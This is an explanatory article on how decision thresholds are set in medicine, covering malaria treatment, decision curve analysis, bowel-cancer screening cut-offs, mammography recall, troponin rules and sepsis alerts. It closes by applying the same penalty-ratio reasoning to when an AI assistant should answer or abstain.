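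Bisoffi and colleagues then used the test's accuracy to calculate the two testing thresholds, and compared these with the share of fevers that malaria causes in each season.

| Patient | Share of fevers due to malaria | Lower and upper thresholds, deaths only | Best action, deaths only | Best action, costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% and 3.1% | Treat | Treat |
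| Under 5, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% and 3.2% | Treat | Treat |
| 5 or over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% and 89.9% | Neither test nor treat | Neither test nor treat |
| 5 or over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3.0% and 60.9% | Test | Treat with a cheaper drug |

The analysis agrees with the official guidance in only one of the eight cases. Malaria is so dangerous for young children, and the drug so safe, that a nurse should treat them even if the test is negative. In the dry season, this means giving malaria drugs to about 30 feverish children for each one whose fever is caused by malaria.

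Including money in the calculation changes the result for older patients. The artemisinin drugs cost about €2 for an adult. If averting a death is worth €3,150, the higher of two values that Bisoffi and colleagues used, the small risk of a fatal reaction adds €0.32. Untreated malaria, with a 0.14% risk of death, costs €4.41. The threshold therefore rises from 7.1% to 2.32/4.41, or about 52.5%. At the lower value of €525, untreated malaria costs less than the drugs, so no adult should get them. An older drug combination costs €0.14, which lowers the threshold to 10.3% at the higher value and makes the combination the best choice in the rainy season. The test costs €0.71, more than it is worth for patients of any age in that season.

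Two of the rows are very close to a threshold. Young children in the dry season are at 3.2% against an upper threshold of 3.1%, and older patients are at 1.7% against a lower threshold of 1.8%. Bisoffi and colleagues think their figure for deaths from the drug is probably too high. Halving it would roughly halve the thresholds based on deaths alone, which would strengthen the case for treating children but move older patients in the dry season from "do nothing" to "test". The results also apply only where malaria is extremely common, and they leave out days of illness and lost work.

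A test can have uses that the formulas leave out. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, discuss an infection of the membranes around the brain that resembles several other infections. A negative result may not justify withholding tuberculosis drugs, but it makes the other infections more likely and may prompt the doctor to look for them. One rapid test also detects resistance to a main tuberculosis drug, which affects the choice of treatment regardless of how certain the diagnosis is.

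### Decision curves

The testing thresholds help a doctor decide whether to use a given test. Researchers who compare several tests, or a test with a statistical model that predicts risk, have a harder problem, because doctors and patients weigh benefit and harm differently. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a solution in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They score each test by its net benefit:

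net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which the doctor would act. Choosing p implicitly sets H/B to p/(1 − p), so the formula converts false positives into the number of true positives they cancel. A decision curve plots the result over a range of reasonable thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. The formula is much older than the curve, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher.

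*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. About 10% of them have the aggressive kind that needs early treatment, and diagnosing it requires a biopsy, which is painful and can cause a serious infection. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. For that doctor, missing an aggressive cancer is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

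Their example includes a test that could narrow down who needs a biopsy. It detects 40% of aggressive cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other men. Suppose a second, more lenient test detects 90% but gives a false alarm in 50%. Among 1,000 men, 100 of whom have an aggressive cancer, the strict test yields 40 true positives and 90 false positives, and the lenient test yields 90 true positives and 450 false positives. The two tests have the following net benefits, in cancers found per 1,000 men.

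| Threshold probability | Strict test | Lenient test | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.3 | 66.3 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 30.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 17.5 | −22.5 | −125.0 |

The lenient test is better at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and the strict one is better at 20%. The lenient test finds 50 more cancers but leads to 360 more needless biopsies, or 7.2 for each extra cancer found. Anyone who would accept that many, meaning anyone with a threshold below 12.2%, should prefer the lenient test. Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds of up to 20% reasonable for this biopsy, so reasonable people could choose either test.

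Neither accuracy nor the area under the ROC curve shows this, because each favors one test whatever the threshold. The strict test classifies 85% of the men correctly and the lenient one 54%, so accuracy favors the strict test. It would favor doing no biopsies even more, since that is right for 90% of the men. The area under the curve, which for a yes-or-no test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.65 for the strict test and 0.70 for the lenient one, so it favors the lenient test.

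The area under the curve also doesn't measure calibration. If a model's predicted risks were all divided by ten, the men would stay in the same order, so the area wouldn't change. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline the biopsy. Net benefit would fall, because only patients whose predicted risk reaches the threshold count as positive.

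The basic formula leaves out the burden of the test itself. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 50, the net benefit falls by 0.02, or 20 cancers per 1,000 men. At a threshold of 20%, that would make the strict test's net benefit negative.

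For an assistant, p/(1 − p) is the penalty ratio L, so net benefit is the share of correct answers minus L times the share of false assertions. The SimpleQA re-scoring, in which each false assertion cancelled one correct answer and then two, is equivalent to reading a decision curve at thresholds of 50% and 67%.

### What doctors do

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether doctors behave as the threshold model predicts. They surveyed 41 people online, all but two of them practicing physicians. Each participant read six case descriptions, three about a possible clot in the lung and three about a patient whose leukemia might return. Within each set of three, the treatment's benefit was high, moderate or low compared with its harm. The probability of a lung clot was always 50%. Fewer participants chose to treat as the benefit shrank.

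| Benefit compared with harm | Lung clot: would treat | Leukemia: would treat |
|---|---|---|
| High | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |
| Moderate | 40 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Low | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

The model predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Pauker and Kassirer's formula, with benefits and harms from the medical literature, favored treatment in all six cases. Most of the participants still withheld treatment when the benefit was low, even though the survey had given them the threshold for the moderate case of each disease and 29 of them said they knew the principles of decision analysis.

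Djulbegovic and colleagues compared two other models with the original. In the regret model, the threshold is still H/(H + B), but B is how much the doctor would regret failing to give a needed treatment, and H is how much the doctor would regret giving a needless one. The participants rated both on sliding scales. The dual-process model combines this intuitive judgment with the calculated one. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give its threshold as

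calculated threshold × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁)],

with a maximum of 1. B₁ and H₁ are the two regrets, H₂ is the harm according to the evidence, and γ is the weight of intuition, from 0 for none up to, but not including, 1. If the doctor would regret a needless treatment more than a missed one, B₁/H₁ is below 1 and the threshold rises above the calculated value. If the regrets are the other way round, it falls.

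Across all 246 decisions, the original model matched participants' choices 68% of the time, the regret model 76% and the dual-process model 85%. However, the two newer models had an advantage because they use each participant's own ratings of the case, while the original applies the same published figures to everyone. A participant who was inclined to withhold treatment may also have rated the regret to match. The survey is good evidence that doctors respond to benefit and harm, but much weaker evidence about the mental process behind their decisions.

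Doctors' thresholds can differ greatly from the calculated ones. For suspected tuberculosis, researchers in Rwanda estimated that treatment does 36 times as much good to the sick as harm to the well, which gives a threshold of 2.7%. The doctors' actual thresholds were between 20% and 60%. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, attribute the difference to regret. They also find it hard to call following the formula rational, because nearly all the patients treated at the calculated threshold would not have tuberculosis.

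But the ratio of 36 includes only illness and death. If treating people who don't have tuberculosis also wastes money or delays the search for what they do have, those harms belong in H too. In Burkina Faso, the price of a €2 drug raised a threshold from 7.1% to 52.5%. The Rwandan doctors may have been counting harms that the calculation left out, but we can't tell from their thresholds alone whether that or regret was the reason.

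### When probability and benefit are not independent

The gap may also arise because people sometimes compare the threshold with the wrong probability. The derivation assumes that B and H do not depend on p. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) object in *The threshold model revisited* that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent.

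Their example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already been treated for a clot for months. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a difference of 5.8 percentage points. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, H is 4.8 and H + B is 5.8, so the threshold is 83%. No guideline requires nearly that much certainty. Comparing the threshold with a patient's 7.1% risk of another clot would count that risk twice, because it is already part of the 5.8-point benefit. A doctor who made that comparison would never prescribe the drug.

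Djulbegovic and colleagues reply by redefining the disease as the tendency to form clots. A patient who has had one clot certainly has that tendency, so p is 1, and the threshold applies to the risk of another clot. Rivaroxaban removes 81% of that risk, so it does more good than harm when the risk is above 4.8%/0.81, or 5.9%. The average patient in the trial had a 7.1% risk and so should take it. Most patients consider a bleed only about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%.

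The figures of 83% and 5.9% are consistent, since 83% of 7.1% is 5.9%. The first is a threshold for the probability of having the tendency, and the second is a threshold for the risk of a clot in someone who has it. So the objection doesn't refute Pauker and Kassirer's formula, but anyone using the formula has to be clear about what p is the probability of.

The redefinition doesn't help if a patient's condition affects both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment. Someone who is gravely ill may be more likely to have tuberculous meningitis and also more likely to die without the drugs. The doctor then needs a separate value of B, and so a separate threshold, for patients in that condition. Doctors already seem to set their thresholds this way. Boyles and colleagues cite a study of adults who also had HIV, in which doctors' threshold for treating tuberculous meningitis was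 a probability of 51.4% if the patient was very stable and 0% if the patient was very unstable.

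## How screening programmes and hospital alerts choose their cut-offs

The threshold formula assumes that a doctor can test or treat everyone whose probability of disease is high enough. A national screening programme may not have enough specialists for that, and a hospital nurse can respond to only a limited number of alarms in a shift. This is partly why organizations that use the same test often choose very different cut-offs.

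### Stool tests for bowel cancer

Many countries screen healthy adults for bowel cancer with a fecal immunochemical test (FIT). People collect a small stool sample at home, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. The screening programme invites anyone whose result reaches the cut-off to have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and can remove polyps, growths that may turn into cancer.

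Cut-offs for bowel cancer screening in Europe differ by a factor of eight, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* and the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026).

| Programme | Cut-off (micrograms of hemoglobin per gram of stool) |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 15 |
| Denmark | 20 |
| France | 30 |
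| Netherlands | 47 (15 until July 2014) |
| Scotland and Wales | 80 |
| England | moving from 120 to 80 |
| Northern Ireland | 120 |

The Dutch programme opened in January 2014 with a cut-off of 15. Based on pilot studies, its planners expected 60% of people to return the kit. Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening*, report that 71% did, and that far more of them tested positive than expected. A smaller share of the positives than expected turned out to have cancer or an advanced adenoma (a large or otherwise high-risk polyp).

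| | Planned, cut-off 15 | Observed, cut-off 15 | Observed, cut-off 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer or an advanced adenoma | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 people tested | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar (2014), in *CRC screening in the Netherlands*, put the number of colonoscopies needed that year at 64,000, against an original estimate of 28,000. Hospitals had no spare capacity, and waiting times grew. To compare ways of reducing demand, they estimated how many deaths from bowel cancer each would fail to prevent per 1,000 colonoscopies avoided. The figure was 48 for postponing the screening of 75-year-olds, 17 for postponing that of 65-year-olds, and 15 for raising the test's cut-off to 47. In July the Dutch National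 Institute for Public Health and the Environment raised the cut-off, after meetings with the health ministry and the Health Council.

These are averages, and the last part of the increase led to more deaths per colonoscopy avoided than the first. A smaller increase, to about 34, would have led to 13 extra deaths per 1,000 colonoscopies avoided, so the further increase from 34 to 47 led to about 19 for each additional 1,000. That is slightly more than postponing the 65-year-olds. A smaller increase combined with some postponement might have done a little better, although the figures are too close to be sure.

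Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues also calculated the effect of applying the higher cut-off to the roughly 130,000 people who took the test before the change. It would have given 6,433 fewer positive results but missed 132 of 911 cancers and 1,351 of 4,319 advanced adenomas, or about 49 fewer positive results for each cancer missed.

The programme repeats the test every two years, which gave many people with a missed growth another chance to have it found. In *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) followed both groups into the next round, when everyone had the cut-off of 47. In the first round, doctors had found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 43.3 of every 1,000 people tested at the lower cut-off and 31.5 at the higher one. After two rounds the totals were 52.6 and 45.6, so the gap narrowed from about 12 to 7. A missed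 case does less harm when another test follows, though some growths become more dangerous within two years.

Kooyker and colleagues write that the Dutch programme raised the cut-off because referrals exceeded colonoscopy capacity. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues say that capacity was not the only reason, and that the original cut-off had failed to give the balance of benefit and harm that the Health Council had recommended. The figures partly support their account, since the programme found almost exactly as many cancers at 47 as its planners had expected at 15. The 2014 participants were older than the programme's usual population, and the kit was a different brand from the one in the pilots. A later trial found that the two brands performed equally, but both gave positive results more often than in an earlier round, perhaps because the manufacturers had changed the fluid that preserves the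 sample. A cut-off of 15 was therefore probably more lenient in 2014 than in the pilots.

Limited capacity can still be counted as a harm in the calculation. When colonoscopies are scarce, each false positive takes a place from someone else, who may be more likely to have cancer. The penalty ratio then depends on the length of the queue and should fall when hospitals hire more staff. Kooyker and colleagues say that limited capacity forces many national programmes to use a higher cut-off than they otherwise would.

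England is now moving in the opposite direction. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and in January 2026 England's health service announced it would lower its cut-off from 120 to 80. Researchers at the University of Sheffield estimated that this would produce 36% more positive results, find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps each year, and prevent 867 deaths a year after 25 years. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), about 3 in 100 people who take the test will need further examination, up from 2 in 100, and the change will eventually save £32 million a year. The rollout will last until March 2028 because screening centres need time to recruit staff.

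The programme in British Columbia has a cut-off of 10, and a Canadian cancer agency recommends that at least half of positive results lead to the discovery of any kind of adenoma. *Correlating Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Test Results with Neoplastic Findings on Colonoscopy* (Shahidi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) found that 52% did, so the programme met the target. Raising the cut-off to 20 would have missed 13.6% of the cancers and increased the share of positives with cancer by only 1.5 percentage points. A target like this is easy to check, but it is a positive predictive value, so it depends on how common adenomas are and does not reflect how much harm a missed cancer does.

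British doctors also use the test for patients who already have symptoms. The recommended cut-off for these patients is 10, according to the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors. A patient in England with a result of 50 would get an urgent referral if a doctor had ordered the test because of symptoms, but a normal screening result if the kit had come in the post. Both decisions can be right, because bowel cancer is much less common among people without symptoms, so referring them requires stronger evidence.

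### Mammography

A woman whose screening mammogram looks suspicious is recalled for more images and sometimes a biopsy. Recall rates differ greatly between countries. *Can mechanical imaging increase the specificity of mammography screening?* gives a US rate of 9.1%, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts it at 10–12%.

In England, breast screening recalled 68,664 women in 2023–24, and 16,677 of them had cancer, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025). The increase given in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) implies that about 1.95 million women were screened that year, so the recall rate was about 3.5%.

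| Per 1,000 women screened | Recalls | Cancers found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 4 to 5.5 | about 86 |
| England, 2023–24 | 35 | 9 | 27 |

About one recall in four led to a cancer diagnosis in England, against roughly one in twenty in the United States. England invites women every three years, while American women often go every year or two, so more cancers have time to develop between English screens. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that English radiologists are better at finding cancer. Frequent screening also makes false positives add up faster. After ten years of annual mammograms, more than half of American women have had at least one false-positive recall.

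van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, held the radiologists and the women constant to isolate the effect of changing the threshold. Their study took place in the Netherlands, where the recall rate is only 2.33%. During their normal work, 21 radiologists scored each mammogram from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion). Five years later the researchers matched 40,829 scores with the women's diagnoses, including cancers that appeared between screens. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91.

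On average, a single radiologist flagged 2.26% of mammograms. If the radiologists flagged one percentage point more, they would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or one for every 34 extra women flagged. If they flagged one point fewer, they would miss another 0.65 cancers per 1,000, or one for every 15 fewer women flagged. The current threshold is about right for anyone who would flag 15 more women to find one more cancer but would not flag 34.

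Van der Waal and colleagues call the threshold optimal mainly because the curve of cancers found begins to flatten there. That is a good place to look, but the shape of the curve doesn't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Someone who would accept 50 recalls for one more cancer should choose a point further along the curve. Studies elsewhere have recommended very different recall rates, including 12–14% and 7–9% in the United States. One UK study suggested 4.6–7% at a woman's first screen and 2.6–4% at later ones. The populations and screening intervals differ, so these ranges don't necessarily reflect different views about how many false alarms are acceptable.

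Recalling more women doesn't always find many more cancers. In an older comparison, recall rates at the first screen ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States, and *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites studies in which high rates did not significantly improve detection. But the Dutch rate had been too low. In 2005, when it was about 1%, a simulation suggested that Dutch radiologists could find many more cancers with a limited number of extra false alarms, and they were then advised to recall about 2% of women.

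Counting recalls also understates their harm. *Factors associated with false-positive mammography at first screen in an Asian population* reports that anxiety after a false alarm can last one to three years. For the first six months, the women's distress was no different from that of women diagnosed with breast cancer. A programme that tracks only recalls and cancers will miss this, because its records on a woman with a false positive end when follow-up tests find nothing.

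### Troponin tests for heart attack

Injured heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Emergency doctors measure it in patients with chest pain, who may be having a heart attack. Many hospitals use two cut-offs, because a single one would have to be low enough that patients below it could safely go home and high enough to justify admitting those above it for treatment.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2020 guidelines describe how to check for a heart attack with two blood tests an hour apart. With one widely used test, doctors can rule it out if the first result is below 12 nanograms per liter and the second differs by less than 3. They rule it in if the first result is 52 or more, or if the level changes by at least 5. Everyone else stays under observation and has further tests. The society chose the lower cut-offs so that at least 99% of the patients ruled out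 would not be having a heart attack, and the upper ones so that at least 70% of those ruled in would be.

Mueller and colleagues (2016) tried the procedure on 1,282 patients in *Multicenter Evaluation of a 0-Hour/1-Hour Algorithm in the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction*.

| Result | Patients | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 813 | 7 |
| Observation | 285 | 64 |
| Ruled in | 184 | 142 |

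Without the observation zone, the doctors would have had to put those 285 patients in one of the other groups. Sending them all home would have raised the number of missed heart attacks from 7 to 71, a third of the total. Admitting them all would have raised the number of false alarms from 42 to 263. Observation avoids both increases, and it is practical because another blood test a few hours later costs little and often settles the diagnosis. The zone corresponds to the range between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, in which a doctor should test before deciding.

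The two targets differ because missing a heart attack is worse than wrongly ruling one in. A patient sent home with a heart attack may die, whereas many of the patients wrongly ruled in have another heart problem that needs hospital care anyway. The 99% target is an average, though. Patients just below the cut-off are at more risk than the group as a whole, so the highest risk accepted when ruling someone out is greater than the 0.9% who were missed.

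A screening programme can afford a sensitive first test if its second test is cheap. A bowel-cancer programme has to send fewer people on to the second test, because that test is a colonoscopy, which is expensive.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the risk score reaches a threshold.

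Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test three years later, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 6,971 patients (18%), including only 843 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 (67%). About seven of every eight patients with an alert did not have sepsis. If doctors had re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

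Even the 843 detected cases overstate the benefit, because doctors had often noticed the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, which is one for every 38 patients with an alert.

No threshold could have given the Epic sepsis model both high sensitivity and few false alarms, because its scores only weakly separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The hit rate of 33% and false-alarm rate of 17% correspond to a d' of only about 0.5, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.63. Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, but *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the thresholds behind these results as standard. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed.

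Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains much of the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when.

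In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

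| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could end up at a very different point on its own curve. The table also shows that the model discriminated best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of the flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon because the base rate there was more than three times as high.

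The ratio of false to true alerts depends on how one counts them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends as a starting point. When each patient was counted once, there were six false alerts for each true one, and the area under the curve was 0.86. When each prediction was counted separately, as a nurse on the ward would see them, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the area was 0.62. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms.

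Hospitals often respond to frequent alarms by silencing repeats for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. But in the Boston data the same rule lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can silence a later correct one. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere, but a hospital that silences alerts should check which ones it loses.

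Hospitals can also put a second test between the alert and the doctor. Wong and colleagues suggest a quick bedside check by a nurse. This takes some of the nurse's time, but it lets the hospital keep a sensitive threshold without starting treatment for everyone the software flags.

Hospitals had used the first version for years before they learned how many false alarms it produced. In the Netherlands, weekly monitoring reports revealed a similar excess within a few months, early enough to change the cut-off in the programme's first year.

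### Who decides, and how patients' values enter

Public bodies set the cut-offs for bowel screening. In the United Kingdom, an expert committee recommends one and each nation's health service decides when to adopt it. Breast screening leaves more to individual judgment. The Dutch programme aims for a recall rate below 2.5%, and British guidelines set limits of 7% for first screens and 3% for later ones, but each radiologist decides which mammograms look suspicious enough to warrant a recall.

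For sepsis alerts, the vendor suggests a threshold, but each hospital chooses its own and may have several. Aquino, writing in a magazine for pathologists, describes a hospital where the alert triggers at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 for inpatients. Singh has called for more regulatory oversight of such software because hospitals had been relying on the developer's own account of its accuracy.

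Patients have little direct say in any of these choices, though the Dutch planners did consider what people were willing to do. In their pilot studies, about 60% of people accepted the stool test but only 22% accepted a colonoscopy as the first test, which was one reason the planners chose the stool test. But participation is only a rough guide to what people value. About 22% of the Dutch participants with a positive result had no colonoscopy on record. Some may have decided that it wasn't worth the discomfort, but others had medical reasons, went to a hospital outside the programme or faced a bill, because Dutch health insurance required patients to pay the first €360 of their yearly costs.

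The Dutch programme applied the same cut-off to everyone, although Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues suggest that one that varied with age might work better. A uniform cut-off restricts people's choices in only one direction. People who dread a colonoscopy more than most can decline it after a positive result, but those who dread cancer more than most, and would gladly have a colonoscopy at a lower level of blood, get a letter saying that their result was normal.

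## Pricing the errors of an assistant

The planners of a bowel-screening programme can weigh the harms once, because it runs one test for one disease. People ask the same assistant about football results and drug doses, and a wrong answer about a dose matters far more. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs a penalty ratio for each kind of question, or at least a sensible average.

### The rule for answering

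For an assistant, Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold becomes L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty ratio. The assistant should answer only when p, the probability that its draft is correct, is above this threshold. The threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. If L is 0, the assistant should always guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit the use of error penalties to control abstention partly to C. K. Chow. In 1970 Chow published the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input, such as a smudged letter, instead of guessing what it is. The rule compares losses. Let A be the loss from giving no answer and F the loss from giving a false one, both measured from the result of a correct answer. The system should answer when

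p > (F − A)/F.

This is the same threshold as before, with L = F/A − 1. Chow's form is easier to use for an assistant because it has a separate term for the penalty for giving no answer. If that penalty doubles and F stays the same, L falls by more than half.

### What each error costs

How serious a false assertion is depends on how much harm it does if the user acts on it and how likely the user is to check it first. Correcting it later also takes time. A student who has built an essay around a false date has to rewrite the essay, and may already have passed the date on to others.

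A needless refusal leaves the user without an answer the assistant could have given. Some users turn to a worse source, and others give up on the question. If needless refusals are frequent, users may abandon the assistant and lose its correct answers too. When the assistant is right to decline, the immediate effect is much the same.

An omission leaves the user without a fact and with no reason to look for it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to leave out an uncertain detail if it isn't essential. That is reasonable for the year a chemist patented a medicine, which few users need. It would be a bad rule for a warning that the medicine may react with grapefruit juice, so much depends on what counts as essential. If a needless warning is penalized 1 point and a missing one 50, the assistant should include the warning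 whenever it is more than about 2% likely to be true.

### Three questions

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. One point equals the nuisance of spending a minute looking something up. Acting on a wrong dose does 500 points of harm on average.

After a pub quiz, two friends ask an AI assistant who played the drums on an old hit. No answer counts as a loss of 1 point for them, and a false answer counts as a loss of 1.25, because it also leaves them believing something untrue.

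A nurse asks an assistant for a drug dose with a formulary, a reference book of medicines, within reach. If the assistant abstains, the nurse looks up the dose and loses 1 point. If the assistant gives a wrong dose, there is a 0.8 probability that it looks odd enough for the nurse to check the formulary, which also loses 1 point. Otherwise the nurse acts on the wrong dose, which loses 500 points. The expected loss from a false answer is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 500 = 100.8 points.

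A parent asks for the same dose at two in the morning, with a sick child and no leaflet. If the assistant abstains, the parent has a 60% chance of getting through to a helpline, after a delay counted as a loss of 20 points. Otherwise the parent guesses or copies a dose from a web forum, and is wrong half the time, with a loss of 500 points. The expected loss from abstaining is therefore 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 500, or 112. The loss from a false answer is the full 500, because the parent cannot check it.

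| | Loss from no answer (A) | Loss from a false answer (F) | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub-quiz fact | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Dose, nurse with a formulary | 1 | 100.8 | 99.8 | 99% |
| Dose, parent at night | 112 | 500 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Dose, parent with no helpline | 300 | 500 | 0.67 | 40% |

If the draft is 90% likely to be right, giving it to the nurse has an expected loss of about 10 points, compared with 1 for abstaining. Giving it to the parent has an expected loss of 50, compared with 112 for abstaining. The assistant should therefore send the nurse to the formulary and answer the parent, even though the drug and the draft are the same.

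In the last row, the parent can't reach a helpline, always guesses, and is wrong 60% of the time. A needless refusal is then the worse error, because it loses 300 points, while a false assertion loses only 200 more than abstaining would have. The assistant should give even a draft that is 45% likely to be right, because the parent's own guess is right only 40% of the time. This uncomfortable result holds only if the assistant must either answer from memory or say nothing, and looking up the dose would be better than both.

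The nurse's habit of checking lowers L only because it is selective. Suppose the nurse instead checked four answers in five at random. The expected harm from a wrong dose would fall by 80% compared with never checking, but so would the time that a correct answer saves, since the nurse would usually open the formulary anyway. L would be 499, the same as for a nurse who never checked. Even if users check most answers, their checking justifies a lower threshold only if they are more likely to check the wrong ones, and plausible errors are the hardest to notice.

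### Asking experts

The most direct way to get L is to ask people who know the setting how many additional correct answers they would need in order to accept one false one. A pharmacist who would accept one wrong dose for every 50 right ones has an L of 50. But many people find it hard to put a number on this.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) tests a less direct method called intuitive weighing. A group first lists every harm of acting needlessly and every harm of failing to act when action would have helped. The members rewrite the harms as statements that don't overlap, rate how important it is to avoid each one, and discuss the ratings. Each member then divides 100 points among all the harms. The share that goes to the harms of needless action is that person's threshold, and the group's threshold is the average.

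The pilot had 95 participants in seven groups. All were postgraduate students with experience in healthcare, and most were doctors. Some also read descriptions of individual patients and decided whether to act. Jacobs and colleagues used those decisions to estimate the probability of disease at which a participant was equally likely to act or not.

| Decision | Groups | Threshold from weighing | Threshold from patient descriptions |
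|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 4 | 50–53% | 36% |
| Switch to second-line HIV drugs | 2 | 24% and 42% | – |
| Isolate a possible early COVID-19 case | 1 | 43% | 24% |

Two of the groups weighed the harms twice, and the table gives their second result. One tuberculosis group moved from 61% to 52%, close to the other groups, though its members hadn't seen those groups' results. When the facilitators asked participants whether they would accept their group's threshold for a real programme, they always said yes, even where their individual thresholds varied considerably.

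The two HIV groups are less reassuring. Their thresholds correspond to penalty ratios of about 0.3 and 0.7, so relative to failing to act, one group considered needless action more than twice as bad as the other did. The group with the lower threshold had listed only four harms of switching needlessly, while the other had listed seven, and Jacobs and colleagues suspect that it would have given more points to needless switching if it had thought of more harms. They also noticed participants arguing strongly for avoiding death even when death was improbable. Only the COVID-19 group included anyone who had been a patient with the disease in question.

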